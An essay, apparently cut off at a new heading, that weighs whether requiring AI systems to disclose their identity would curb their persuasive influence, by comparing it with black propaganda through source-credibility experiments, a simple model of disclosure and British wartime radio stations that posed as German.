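# Is disclosing an AI system's identity the key safeguard against AI persuasion? The comparison with black propaganda

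## How a false source is supposed to make a message persuasive

Black propaganda is propaganda that names a false source. An army produces it by signing leaflets with the name of an enemy unit, and a company does so by sending newspapers letters from made-up customers. White propaganda names its true source, and grey propaganda leaves the source unclear. The usual explanation for the disguise is that people judge a message partly by who seems to be sending it, so a sender they distrust can be more persuasive by posing as someone they trust.

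That explanation is now also applied to artificial intelligence. People can mistake an AI system's writing or speech for a human's, and a common proposal for limiting AI's influence is to make these systems disclose that they are AI. If AI persuades the way black propaganda does, by passing for a person or a trusted institution, disclosure should remove most of its influence. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much a false source adds to a message's persuasiveness, which psychologists have been measuring for about 75 years.

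The apparent source of a message is whoever the audience thinks is speaking. The operator is the person, company or state that sends the message or runs the AI system and chooses its aim. In black propaganda these are different parties, and the audience does not know it.

### Sorting propaganda by its source

*Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) sorts propaganda by both source and accuracy, so its definitions are slightly messier than the ones above. In this scheme, white propaganda has a correctly identified source and tends to be accurate, black propaganda has a hidden or false source and spreads lies, and grey propaganda falls somewhere between.

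Propaganda is harder to classify when its stated source is false but its content is accurate. In 2003, eleven American newspapers printed identical letters about the successes of rebuilding Iraq, apparently from soldiers serving there. Reporters questioned six of the soldiers, who denied having written the letters but agreed with what was in them. A seventh learned of his letter when his father congratulated him on getting it published. Jowett and O'Donnell call this grey propaganda because the information was acceptable and the supposed authors were not hostile. Judged by source alone, it is black propaganda, because the letters carried the names of people who had not written them. Source alone is also the better test for thinking about disclosure, since a speaker with a false identity can still tell the truth.

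The operator hopes to benefit from source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the apparent source is. Expertise means knowing the truth, and trustworthiness means being willing to tell it. A tobacco company's chemist, for example, may be very expert but not very trustworthy. An operator can fake source credibility because it depends on what the audience believes about the source.

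### Two routes from operator to audience

Jowett and O'Donnell describe two ways of hiding an operator. They offer both as models of disinformation, which they usually count as black propaganda.

In the deflective source model, the operator invents a source and delivers the message through it. The audience believes the message comes from the invented source and never connects the message with the operator. The British radio stations that posed as German during the Second World War fit this model, and so does a language model that posts online as a local resident.

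The legitimating source model adds a step. The operator secretly places a message with an outlet that the audience already trusts, and the outlet publishes it, perhaps in its own words. The operator then passes the published version on to the audience as the outlet's own. British intelligence did this in New York before the United States entered the war. It subsidised a radio station, WRUL, whose rules allowed it to broadcast only material that had already appeared in the American press. So the British put their material into friendly newspapers first and then quoted the newspapers on air. A Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1959 described the same routine in Burma. His department received draft articles from Moscow, translated them into Burmese and got them into local papers as the work of Burmese authors. Copies went back to Moscow, and Soviet broadcasts quoted them as Burmese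 opinion.

When a deflective source is exposed, nothing remains of it, because the station or resident never existed. A legitimating source survives exposure because the newspaper is real and did print the story, and the broadcaster quoted it correctly. A listener could check all of this and still need information about the operator to learn who wrote the story.

Other false sources lend no credibility at all. The Russian secret police wrote *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* in 1903 as the supposed minutes of a secret Jewish council plotting to rule the world. Readers were not meant to trust the council, because the forgery worked as a confession intended to damage its supposed source. Conspiracy theorists kept circulating it after it was exposed as a forgery in 1921, presumably because it suited what they already believed.

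Jowett and O'Donnell write in their textbook that the success of black propaganda depends on the receiver's willingness to accept "the credibility of the source and the content of the message". Retellings often leave out the content, which makes the disguise look like the whole mechanism. Disclosing who the speaker is directly affects only the credibility of the source. The two conditions also interact, because an operator who misjudges the audience writes something that does not fit the supposed source, and the disguise starts to look suspicious.

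### What happens when only the source changes

Measuring how much a source contributes requires keeping the content fixed and changing the name on it. Hovland and Weiss did this with students in a Yale history course in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. Among many other questions, they gave their views on four current controversies and rated the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, an experimenter came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets with one article on each controversy.

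The topics were the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, based on essentially the same facts, and ended with the name of an author or periodical. Some students saw a name that the class trusted, while others saw the same text with a name that the class did not trust. The submarine article named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. Every booklet contained two trusted and two distrusted sources. The students answered questions about their opinions and the facts immediately after reading, and again four weeks later without warning.

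Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 122 readings for each kind of source. The net changes in opinion reported below are the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over four weeks (points) | −10.7 | +7.4 |
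| Net opinion change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Facts correct out of 4, immediately | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Facts correct out of 4, after four weeks | 2.58 | 2.67 |

The same words changed more than three times as many opinions, on balance, under a trusted name as under a distrusted one, which at first sight strongly supports the argument about disclosure. But the students learned the facts equally well from both sources, so distrust only stopped them from accepting the arguments. A month later, that resistance had gone.

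The gap also varied widely by topic. On submarines it was 36% for the trusted source against zero for the distrusted one. On cinemas a film-gossip columnist (16.7%) did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine (12.9%), although far more of the class trusted *Fortune*. Because no group read the articles without a source, Hovland and Weiss concede in a footnote that they cannot tell whether a trusted name makes a message more persuasive or a distrusted name makes it less so. If most of the gap comes from distrust, revealing the real source achieves little unless the audience actively distrusts it.

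### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. Hovland and two other colleagues had named it in 1949, after finding that some opinions had changed more in American soldiers who had watched an army film nine weeks earlier than in those who had watched it five days earlier. They first guessed that people forget who was speaking but remember the arguments. Hovland and Weiss found that many of their students could still name the distrusted sources after four weeks, so they preferred a weaker version, that people may remember the source but stop connecting it with the topic unless something prompts them.

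For decades other researchers struggled to reproduce the effect. In a long series of experiments, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988) found it mostly when people learned about the bad source after reading the message rather than before.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets and found no true sleeper effect on average. Agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium) between the first and the later measurement, but opinions rose by the same amount in control groups that had read nothing. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, so the gap between the two narrowed mainly because the credible messages became less persuasive.

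Agreement did rise, by about 0.25, when the discrediting information came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about what they read, for example because the topic affected them directly. When the discrediting information came first, agreement stayed roughly flat. The rise was also larger in studies where fewer people could recall the discrediting information, which fits the idea that memory explains the rise.

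A correction works well at first if it arrives after an attentive audience has absorbed the arguments. In those conditions, the message moved people by only 0.11 compared with no message, but these are also the conditions in which the correction's effect wears off. In the remaining conditions, which include all the early warnings, the message moved people by 0.29 straight away despite the warning. The exact figures deserve little weight because the experiments were small, with a median of 27 people in the discredited groups, and mostly used American students. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a single disclosure, whether it comes before or after the message, would cancel a good argument for long.

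Reminding people of the source may work better. In a 1953 experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland measured participants' opinions twice, three weeks apart, and reminded some of them of the source just before the second measurement. In that measurement, the credible source's advantage over the distrusted one was 0.75 with the reminder and 0.02 without it.

The pooled data also partly supply the baseline that the Yale experiment lacked. Immediately after reading, people who saw a credible source were more persuaded than people who saw no source by only 0.09, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who received discrediting information were less persuaded than the no-source group by 0.31. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers give an unnamed source the benefit of the doubt. If so, an operator gains little by claiming a credible source instead of naming none, and the disguise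 helps mainly by hiding a source that readers would distrust.

A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), pooled 53 data sets, many from the same experiments, with 4,502 participants in total. Messages from highly credible sources were more persuasive than identical messages from sources with low credibility, by 0.35 immediately and by 0.21 about two weeks later. The immediate advantage was 0.75 among people who had no existing attitude and knew little or a moderate amount about the topic, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 among people who already had an attitude. A false source should therefore help most with an unfamiliar product or an obscure foreign dispute, and much less with abortion or gun control.

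### The argument, step by step

The case for disclosure as the key safeguard can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Black propaganda persuades because the audience takes a false source for a real and credible one.
2. AI persuades in the same way, by passing for a person or an institution that the audience trusts.
3. Telling people that the speaker is an AI corrects their mistake.
4. Once people no longer make the mistake, most of the persuasive effect disappears.

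Conclusion: making AI systems disclose that they are AI would remove most of their persuasive influence.

The conclusion depends on the claim that the effect disappears, which is easy to leave unstated. The laboratory evidence is most mixed on this claim. Sources clearly matter, and they matter a lot on unfamiliar topics. But even an openly distrusted source has some persuasive effect, and a trusted source's advantage shrinks within weeks.

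Disclosing that a system is an AI also differs from exposing black propaganda in what it reveals. Black propaganda conceals who is behind the message. Readers of a forged leaflet already knew that people had written it, so the closest equivalent to exposing the forgery would be telling people who runs the AI system. The history of propaganda cannot settle whether telling them that it is an AI has a similar effect.

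### Four things a disclosure can reveal

Suppose a comment appears under a news story about a ballot measure on hospital staffing. It is signed "Anna, a nurse" and argues against the measure. In fact, a language model wrote it for a hospital chain, along with forty others under different names.

Identity disclosure tells readers that an AI wrote the comment. This rules out Anna as the author, although some readers may conclude that a real nurse had help writing it. Operator disclosure tells them that the hospital chain is behind the comment. Most readers would probably want to know this above all, and it would be just as useful if the chain had hired human copywriters. Purpose disclosure tells them that the comment is meant to persuade them to vote no. If purpose disclosure works, it does so through persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how.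 There is a hint of this in the 1949 army study, where the film changed opinions less among soldiers who thought its purpose was propaganda than among those who thought it was information. Hovland and Weiss point out, though, that suspicious people may just be harder to persuade in general.

A false source can also hide how many speakers there are. Readers who see forty-one comments opposing a measure, all apparently from nurses, may infer that nurses oppose it. If each comment carried a notice that an AI wrote it, readers still would not know that one system, working for one client, wrote them all.

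One of these disclosures can be made without the others. A chatbot may say that it is an AI and name the company that built it without disclosing that a client has paid for its opinions. A political advertisement may name its sponsor but not disclose that its voice is synthetic.

### How much persuasion a disclosure would remove

A simple model shows how the pieces combine:

share of persuasion removed = *m* × *r* × *s* × *c*

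Here *m* is the share of the audience that is mistaken about the source, and *r* is the share of those people whom the disclosure reaches and convinces. People who scroll past a label, or who see it and do not believe it, are not counted in *r*. The share of the persuasive effect that depends on the mistake is *s*, and the share of messages that carry the disclosure is *c*.

A disclosure changes the outcome only when a mistaken person encounters a labelled message and takes in the label. The message then loses a fraction *s* of its effect on that person. Averaging over all people and all messages gives the product.

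In an invented example, 60% of an audience are mistaken about the source, 80% of those people take in the disclosure, 30% of the persuasive effect depends on the mistake, and 20% of messages carry the label. Then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0288, so the disclosure removes about 3% of the persuasion. Other figures would give a different result. If every message were labelled, for example, the disclosure would remove about 14%.

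The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, however, so one low factor is enough to make the effect of disclosure small. For a disclosure to remove half of the persuasion, every factor has to be at least 0.5, and if all four are equal, each has to be about 0.84.

Of the four, the experiments on credibility help estimate only *s*. In the averages that Kumkale and Albarracín report, a message from a credible source immediately moved people by 0.63, compared with no message, and a discredited message moved them by 0.19. If a disclosure turned a credible source into a discredited one, it would therefore remove about 70% of the effect. The Yale figures of 23.0% and 6.6% give nearly the same result. If the disclosure merely left people without a source, it would remove the 0.09 that a credible name adds, or about 14%. These ratios are rough because the averages come from different sets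 of experiments. Where an AI label falls between 14% and 70% depends on whether people regard an AI as a discredited source, like *Pravda*, or as no particular source.

The advantage of a credible source, *s*, probably shrinks over time. At the later measurement, credible and discredited messages both had an effect of 0.30 compared with no message, which would make *s* zero. But experiments that compared the two kinds of source directly still found a gap of 0.24, so zero is likely too low.

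The model also depends on the four factors being independent, which they may well not be in practice. An operator whose message depends on deception has the most reason to leave the label off, while an honest company labels even a chatbot that nobody took for a person. If, in the example, 60% of the whole audience is mistaken about the source but only 10% of the people who see labelled messages would otherwise be mistaken, disclosure removes about 0.5% of the persuasion instead of 3%.

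## Radio Deutschland and the British stations that posed as German

Radio Deutschland, a British station that broadcast to Germany during the Second World War, is a popular example of black propaganda. The usual story is that its frequency was close to a real German station's, so people found it by accident while turning the dial, and most of them thought it was German. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, supposedly acknowledged this too. If this is true, almost the whole audience was mistaken about the source, and exposing the station could have removed much of its influence.

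The story is badly sourced, however. The online encyclopedia entry on Radio Deutschland relies on one popular book about forgotten figures of the twentieth century and gives no dates, frequency or staff names. Other British stations that posed as German are much better documented, and the letters, reports and interrogations about them give some idea of what their listeners believed.

### Whether Radio Deutschland existed

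In his diary entry for 28 November 1943, Goebbels worried about a British station, the "so-called 'Calais Soldiers Broadcast'". He wrote that it "evidently originates in England" and used the wavelength of "Radio Station Deutschland" when that station shut down during air raids. Rowen (2003), in a paper for the New York Military Affairs Symposium, quotes the entry from Louis Lochner's English translation.

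In this entry, "Radio Station Deutschland" is the real German station. Lochner was presumably translating *Deutschlandsender*, the name of a national station that the Otago Daily Times' *German Radio Network* (1943) called Germany's principal one. The British station, Soldatensender Calais ("Soldiers' Station Calais"), posed as a German forces station in occupied France but did not fool Goebbels.

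Most of the Radio Deutschland story fits Soldatensender Calais. It was British, it broadcast close to the Deutschlandsender's frequency, Germans came across it by accident, and Goebbels wrote about it. Someone retelling the diary entry could easily have given the British station the German one's name. The names were also unusually confusing in autumn 1943. *Music Goes to War* (Studdert, 2014) describes a German decision to rename the Deutschlandsender the Deutschland-Soldaten-Sender that October, just as the British were launching their own Soldatensender. Another secret British station was called *Das wahre Deutschland* ("The True Germany").

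Radio Deutschland was most likely Soldatensender Calais under the wrong name, since a mix-up of names explains every detail of the story. There could still have been a separate Radio Deutschland, because the British ran dozens of secret stations and the lists of them are incomplete.

### Gustav Siegfried Eins

The Political Warfare Executive (PWE) was the secret British agency for propaganda against the enemy. Sefton Delmer ran its best-known German stations. He was a British journalist who had grown up in Berlin and covered Hitler's 1932 election campaign from inside the Nazi entourage. When he began, the British already had a secret left-wing station on which German exiles called on their countrymen to rise up against Hitler. Few people listened to it, according to *How to Win an Information War*, an Air Mail article on Peter Pomerantsev's book of the same name about Delmer.

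Delmer took nearly the opposite approach. His first station, Gustav Siegfried Eins, went on the air on 23 May 1941. The name was "GS1" in the German army's phonetic alphabet, and the letters stood for nothing. Its speaker called himself Der Chef, "the Chief", and claimed to be a Prussian officer of the old school, loyal to Hitler and disgusted by the party officials who ran the country in Hitler's name. Peter Seckelmann, a refugee from Berlin, played him.

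The programme sounded like a secret military network. Der Chef opened by calling other stations, GS18 and GS47, which did not exist. He read out messages in a code that the German security services could easily break. As Rowen describes it, a decoded message might tell Hans to meet Johan at the Odeon at two o'clock on Tuesday, and the police would waste time watching Germany's many Odeon cinemas. In the first broadcast he referred to an earlier one, so that officials monitoring foreign radio would think they had missed it.

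Listeners therefore believed they were eavesdropping. This made them less likely to use their persuasion knowledge, because people who think they are overhearing a private conversation have little reason to ask what the speaker wants from them. They mostly heard scandal. Der Chef claimed that wounded soldiers were receiving syphilitic blood from captured Poles and Slavs, and that an Italian diplomat in Berlin was sleeping with the wives of German officers. In December 1941 he described an orgy held by a German admiral, after the British navy had asked Delmer for something that would spread discontent among U-boat crews.

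Six months after the orgy broadcast, the politician Sir Stafford Cripps complained to the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, about "the most foul and filthy pornography". Eden replied that the station's purpose was "to turn Germans against Germans", not to win them over to the British side.

A British announcer could hardly have done this. Listeners had no way to check a story about an admiral's private life, so they could judge it only by whether the speaker was in a position to know, as an insider would be. In the previous section's model, *s*, the share of the effect that depends on the mistake, was probably high. Delmer thought so too. Smithsonian magazine's *Fighting the Nazis With Fake News* quotes his later remark that the audience would have "shrunk to zero" if listeners had been able to see where the British recorded these messages.

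Something similar to Delmer's thought experiment later happened. In March 1942 a British magazine, the *National Review*, revealed that GS1 was British, and on 26 April the Nazi weekly *Das Reich* passed this on to German readers. Delmer and his colleague Richard Crossman concluded that such leaks threatened the PWE's existence. Yet on 18 June an informant in Stockholm, who did not know who ran GS1, wrote that according to reports from Germany, it was the most popular station there. Studdert found his letter in the British archives. GS1 kept broadcasting until the autumn of 1943.

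Neither piece of evidence proves that the exposure failed, because nobody counted listeners before and after it and the informant may have been relying on old reports. But the article in *Das Reich* probably did less damage than a look into the studio would have. Many listeners probably never saw it, and some who did may not have believed it. Der Chef attacked Nazi officials, so a Nazi newspaper would have had good reason to call him a British agent whether or not he was one. In the model, *r*, the share of mistaken people whom the disclosure reaches and convinces, would be low. Exposure by an untrusted party may therefore do little even when the message depends almost completely on its false source.

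The British eventually closed GS1 to free up resources. The last programme depicted the Gestapo bursting into the studio and shooting Der Chef. The engineer who played the recording did not understand German and reportedly broadcast the death twice.

### Soldatensender Calais

By then Delmer had moved on to less theatrical deception. In February 1943 the PWE started Kurzwellensender Atlantik ("Shortwave Station Atlantic"), which posed as a German forces station for U-boat crews. Soldatensender Calais, aimed at soldiers in France and Norway, joined it that autumn. The two stations shared much of their material, and announcers often introduced them together. Their studio was in the English village of Milton Bryan, Bedfordshire.

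A German forces station could plausibly play American jazz, so jazz alone did not prove that a station belonged to the enemy. The propaganda ministry in Berlin found the real stations hard to control. The staff of Soldatensender Belgrad, in occupied Yugoslavia, began with only about sixty records, so they sent a colleague to Vienna, who returned with a crate of music that domestic stations could not play. They broadcast all of it, including the song that became famous as "Lili Marleen". In early 1944 Hans Hinkel, the official in charge of radio entertainment, was still complaining that the forces stations ignored his guidelines.

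Calais was also very easy to receive. GS1 had broadcast on shortwave, which the cheap "people's receiver" could not pick up. Calais used medium wave, which these sets could receive, and by 1941 some 65% of German homes had one. The British had bought the station's 500-kilowatt transmitter from an American manufacturer, which had built it for a station in New Jersey, but US regulators allowed no more than 50 kilowatts. It could change frequency in under half a minute, while ordinary transmitters took hours, so it could escape German jamming. When bombers approached, German stations went silent to avoid guiding them to their targets, but Calais stayed on the air, so someone looking for news during a raid might find little else on the dial.

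The programmes consisted mostly of music and news. The British army had captured an entire German forces band in Africa, and Henry Zeisel, its leader, continued to play with his musicians for German soldiers from England. The American intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), supplied more music. Agnes Bernelle, a half-Jewish actress who had fled Berlin as a girl, played a flirtatious announcer called Vicky. According to Durham University's *From Woburn to the St Petersburg Troll Factory* (2019), she recalled that banned jazz was the main attraction for soldiers, and that she read news and disguised propaganda between the records.

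Much of the news was real. A German news agency had left a teleprinter in London at the outbreak of war, and it still worked, so Delmer's staff received the same official bulletins as German newspapers. They added details from aerial photographs, prisoners' letters and hidden microphones in prison camps. The stations could report what a raid had destroyed, congratulate a sailor on the birth of his child and give the results of football matches between U-boat crews. According to Rowen, 90% of what Atlantik broadcast was straight German news and events. Delmer did not want his staff to tell lies by accident, because a careless mistake would waste the credibility that the deliberate lies depended on.

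Delmer's formula for the mixture was "cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt". The dirt could be subtle. Broadcasts repeatedly suggested that the divisions in France that seemed most ready for combat would be the first sent to the Eastern Front, which gave soldiers a reason to be less ready. They also suggested that German prisoners of war earned good wages in America. A soldier could not check either claim, but he could often check the football scores and reports of bomb damage broadcast around them. He could therefore come to trust the station as he listened, without having to believe that a Prussian officer was behind it.

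### What listeners believed

The PWE did not expect the disguise to fool many people. In October 1943 it distinguished black stations, which had to deceive listeners about where they were and who ran them, from grey stations, which only had to persuade listeners that the British did not run them. Studdert points out that Atlantik and Calais were grey by this standard, but they were black by the definitions used here because they named a false source.

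Some listeners did believe the stations were German. A group of captured U-boat men thought the commander of U-boats in Paris had approved Atlantik. This astonished the PWE, since the station played American jazz and broadcast complaints and personal attacks that no head of the U-boat service would have sponsored. Others weren't sure. Soon after Calais started, soldiers wrote to the propaganda ministry to ask whether they were allowed to listen to it, which they would have had little reason to do if they had been certain it was German.

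The most detailed of these letters, which the ministry received on 6 December 1943, came from a lieutenant named Heinz Mende. He had tuned in by chance on 23 November, at home in Saxony, while bombers were attacking Berlin. He first heard jazz, and his wife was afraid he had found a foreign station. Then the announcer identified the station as Soldatensender Calais and described what the previous day's raid had hit in Berlin and how many people had lost their homes. Mende found this strange because German news did not usually give such details. His wife remembered colleagues at Siemens talking about a station that came in clearly during air raids and reported this kind of news.

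Mende detected "the poison of enemy propaganda" in almost every item, but he couldn't decide who was behind the station. If it was German, he wrote, he did not understand German propaganda. If it was an enemy station, someone urgently needed to warn the public, because so many people were listening.

Goebbels wrote his diary entry five days after Mende tuned in, and he too was struck by the accuracy of the damage reports. He noted that the broadcasts showed "the English know exactly what they have destroyed and what not". This accuracy had made Mende suspicious of the source. Goebbels had no doubt about the source, but he worried because the accurate reports made for "a very clever job of propaganda".

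The army issued warnings within a few months of the first broadcast. On 5 February 1944 the commander of the 709th Infantry Division sent his regimental and battalion commanders an order, quoted by Rowen, in which he complained of the "dangerous propaganda" from "the provocative enemy station 'Soldatensender Calais'". The order suggests that soldiers were listening, but it is poor evidence of what they believed, since it went to officers and a warning would have made sense whether or not soldiers thought the station was German.

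The other testimony is mixed. Werner Daniels, a jazz fan who edited a wartime newsletter, remembered that he and his friends wondered who was behind the stations and saw them as "a sort of war cabaret". A man who had been at school in wartime Germany told Rowen that the pupils laughed behind the back of their Greek teacher, who heard Calais over a loudspeaker in the hallway and took it for ordinary news. In February 1945 a German deserter sent Vicky a fan letter in which he expressed doubts about the station but did not seem to mind, writing that "the chief thing is that you are there".

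Smithsonian magazine's *One of the Allies’ Secret Weapons Against the Nazis*, which draws on diaries, memoirs and thousands of pages of transcripts, divides the audience into people who believed the stations were authentic, people who saw through them and changed the channel, and people who were suspicious but listened anyway. It gives no proportions, which would be difficult to estimate. A British officer who interrogated 200 German prisoners in Africa concluded that Atlantik had "a surprisingly large audience", but this describes how many people listened to the station, not how many believed it was German. The Salisbury Review's *Britain’s hero of lies* says 40% of German prisoners were listening to Der Chef by 1945, but his station, GS1, had been off the air since 1943, so the figure must be for another station or year.

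The share of the audience that was mistaken, *m*, is therefore unknown for Calais. It was above zero, as the U-boat prisoners show. But there is very little evidence that most Germans took the station for a German one, and the people who ran it would not have expected them to.

### An excuse to listen

Many people saw through the disguise, but the British kept it up, partly because Germany had made listening to foreign stations a crime in 1939. New radios came with an orange tag on the tuning knob to remind the owner of the ban. Offenders could go to prison, and later in the war courts could sentence them to death. In September 1943 the Gestapo in Düsseldorf noted that arrests had risen considerably and called for a few severe sentences to be published quickly as a deterrent.

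By posing as German, Soldatensender Calais gave its listeners a defence if they were caught. Several prisoners told the British how much they admired Atlantik's cover, and some explained that if an officer walked in during a news bulletin, the men could show that they had sincerely believed it was an ordinary German station. Most of what an officer might overhear supported this defence, since it was German dance music, official news or a speech by Hitler. The strong signal also made it believable that someone had found the station by accident. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, conceded that Germans with "the best of intentions" could come across it this way.

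In a passage of his book quoted by The Spectator Australia, Pomerantsev argues more broadly that the station knew its listeners were not fooled, and that the listeners needed "the emotional and physical safety of play-acting" as if they might be. Play-acting kept them physically safer by giving them a defence if an officer came to the door, and emotionally safer by easing their consciences. A soldier who tuned in to London had to admit to himself that he was listening to the enemy, but on Calais he heard German voices talking about "us" and could avoid the question. The Salisbury Review reports that Pomerantsev calls this "consensual self-deception". Another review of the book, CEPA's *Propaganda Home and Abroad*, describes it as a "psychological escape route" from Nazi propaganda.

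The evidence for the physical excuse is fairly good, because prisoners described it themselves. The emotional excuse is plausible, but it is Pomerantsev's interpretation of what people thought and felt, which nobody at the time could measure. Prisoners also had a reason to stress that they had known all along, since few people like to admit to an interrogator that they were tricked.

Unlike credibility, an excuse depends on what the listener can plausibly claim to believe, whatever he actually believes. A sailor who was certain that Atlantik was British could still use the excuse, as long as his officer could not prove that he knew. Telling him privately who ran the station would have changed nothing, but telling the whole crew in front of the officer would have destroyed the excuse, because everyone would then have known that everyone else knew. An order like the one to the 709th Division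 could have had this effect if battalion commanders passed it on to their men.

By the end of the war some soldiers no longer needed an excuse to listen. Emil Mangelsdorff, a jazz musician who served as a radio operator, remembered a lieutenant walking into the bunker in April 1945 while the men were listening to Delmer's station, by then renamed Soldatensender West. They switched it off, but the lieutenant told them to leave it on, listened for a while and laughed.

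### The BBC German Service

The BBC's German Service, which started in 1938, broadcast to Germany as an openly British station, and nearly all its newsreaders were British. The University of Exeter's *BBC broadcast information about Britain’s military setbacks to win hearts and minds* explains that the BBC feared its news would seem less objective if refugees and known opponents of the Nazis read it. Delmer instead built his stations around exiles and prisoners who could pass as loyal Germans.

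An openly British station started at a disadvantage. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people who learned that a message came from a discredited source were considerably less persuaded at first than people who saw no source. The BBC tried to overcome this by reporting British setbacks as well as successes. Vike Martina Plock, the Exeter researcher who studied its archives, argues that this made the rest of the news more believable, and that listeners also took it as a sign that Britain was strong and confident of winning.

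It seems to have worked on many people. Studdert cites a Gestapo estimate from late 1941 of a million German listeners, and the historian Michael Balfour thought the number kept rising as German news became less credible. Prisoners of war confirmed that the programmes were popular. The University of Exeter acknowledges that no one can know the true figure. Still, listeners could come to trust a source they knew was the enemy, and they risked prison to hear it with no cover story if caught.

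The disguise may still have mattered despite the BBC's success, because the BBC and Calais did not necessarily reach the same Germans. Rowen suspects that the audience of an openly British station consisted largely of people who already opposed the Nazis. A committed opponent could listen to London under a blanket at home, but a sailor in a U-boat shared a loudspeaker with the rest of the crew, so the excuse of having taken Calais for a German station probably decided whether he listened.

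The disguise also protected the BBC. Since the government officially disowned Delmer's stations, they could broadcast rumours that would have ruined the BBC's reputation if it had aired them. Balfour considered this one of their important contributions. This benefit to the operator did not depend on what the audience thought of the false source.

### How little anyone knows about the effects

Most of the people who judged the stations a success had worked for or with them. Delmer's 1962 memoir is unreliable, and Smithsonian magazine describes his stories as a confusing mix of fact and fiction. The PWE, which produced its own wartime reports, had to defend its work against critics in London. Prisoners who praised a British radio station were talking to British interrogators, who would decide how comfortable their captivity was.

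Rowen blames the gaps in the evidence on the destruction of almost all the records at the end of the war. That overstates the loss, since Studdert quotes dozens of PWE documents from the National Archives and monitoring services transcribed many of the broadcasts. But the records that would answer the question were never made. British officials planned to survey Germans in May 1945 but dropped the idea. Nobody compared the morale of soldiers who listened with that of soldiers who didn't, and even that comparison would have been hard to interpret, because demoralised soldiers were probably more likely to listen in the first place.

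The best indirect evidence comes from German denials. After Atlantik reported that the rising number of deaths was causing insurance companies financial trouble, the official German news agency put out a long rebuttal. Wilhelm Schepmann, the new head of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, publicly denied a rumour that he was planning an armed force to rival that of the SS. Officials do not usually deny rumours that nobody has heard, but the denials do not show how many people believed these rumours or whether anyone acted on them.

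Some of the best stories about these stations are ambiguous. Rowen takes one from Delmer's memoir. Soldatensender Calais had been hinting that the Americans had a new phosphorus shell that could penetrate anything. A German general holding a fort near Cherbourg said his orders were to fight to the last man, but added that he would have no hope of holding out if the Americans used one of these shells on him. They hit the fort's wall with a normal anti-tank round, and he gave up. He may have believed in the shell, but because he proposed the terms of his own defeat, he sounds like someone looking for a respectable way out, which the broadcasts had given him. If so, it hardly matters whether he thought the station was German.

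In March 1945 Goebbels wrote that Allied broadcasts had a "grateful audience" in Germany and were beginning to have "a noticeable effect". By then the Allies were on German soil, and no one could have separated the effect of the broadcasts from the effect of losing the war. Alec Bishop, the PWE's deputy head, praised Delmer's contribution warmly in April 1945 but admitted that its precise impact was impossible to measure. Rowen counts Crossman, Delmer's former colleague, among the writers who later dismissed the whole effort as a waste of time.

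### What exposure removes

Exposing one of these stations amounted to operator disclosure, because Germans then learned that the British ran it. How much influence this could remove depended on what the station gained by posing as German.

GS1 depended on its false source for credibility. Der Chef's stories were worth hearing only if he was a German insider, so a listener who became convinced that he was a refugee in an English studio had no reason left to believe them. The argument for disclosure therefore fits GS1 well, although convincing listeners would have been difficult. For the same reason, it fits the false official announcements that the British broadcast on German frequencies in 1945.

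Soldatensender Calais depended much less on being taken for German. Much of its credibility came from reports that listeners could check against what they saw around them, and these were just as accurate whoever had written them. Knowing that the station was British might even have made its bomb damage reports more convincing, since the British had dropped the bombs. By November 1944 the PWE assumed that the German command knew the station was both well informed and misleading. It saw this as an opportunity. If the station hinted that the Americans were about to use their new B-29 bombers against Germany, German intelligence would have to work out whether this was a bluff or preparation for a real attack.

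The British were not very careful about keeping the secret either. From May 1944 Delmer's team turned the station's scripts into a newspaper for German troops, *Nachrichten für die Truppe* ("News for the Troops"), and printed about two million copies a night for Allied aircraft to drop. Any soldier who read the paper and listened to the radio could see that they had the same source. Studdert thinks this further gave away the station's origins, but that this was largely irrelevant by then because Germany was losing and few people still trusted the official news.

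Only public exposure could have removed the excuse. The excuse was valuable only because listeners faced penalties, so the comparison with other cases is limited. Someone who reads a disguised message in a country with a free press doesn't need an excuse to give the police. A milder form may survive, for example when people enjoy a rumour from a dubious website and would rather not ask where it came from.

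Third, the disguise attracted an audience, and exposure could do least about this. The format of a forces station and a frequency close to the Deutschlandsender brought in people who were looking for something else, and they stayed for the music and the news. Smithsonian magazine quotes an OSS officer who considered the entertainment "by far its most important" side, because it built the audience and put listeners in the right frame of mind for the subversive material that followed. Warning people that the British were behind the station did not weaken its signal or make the jazz less appealing, and could even advertise it. Allied troops later found a German memo headed "DANGEROUS ENEMY PROPAGANDA", which instructed officers to warn their men about Soldatensender Calais while taking care "not to popularize the name".

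## Forged official voices, from wartime radio to AI clones

Much of what Soldatensender Calais broadcast was worth hearing even for a German who knew that the British ran it. But someone who hears an order such as "leave the city tonight" on the radio gets no argument to weigh and few facts to check, so he has little reason to obey unless he thinks it comes from people entitled to give it. In the model from the first section, *s*, the share of the effect that depends on the mistake about the source, should be close to 1 for orders. They are therefore the messages most likely to lose most of their influence when that mistake is corrected.

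### Taking over German frequencies in 1945

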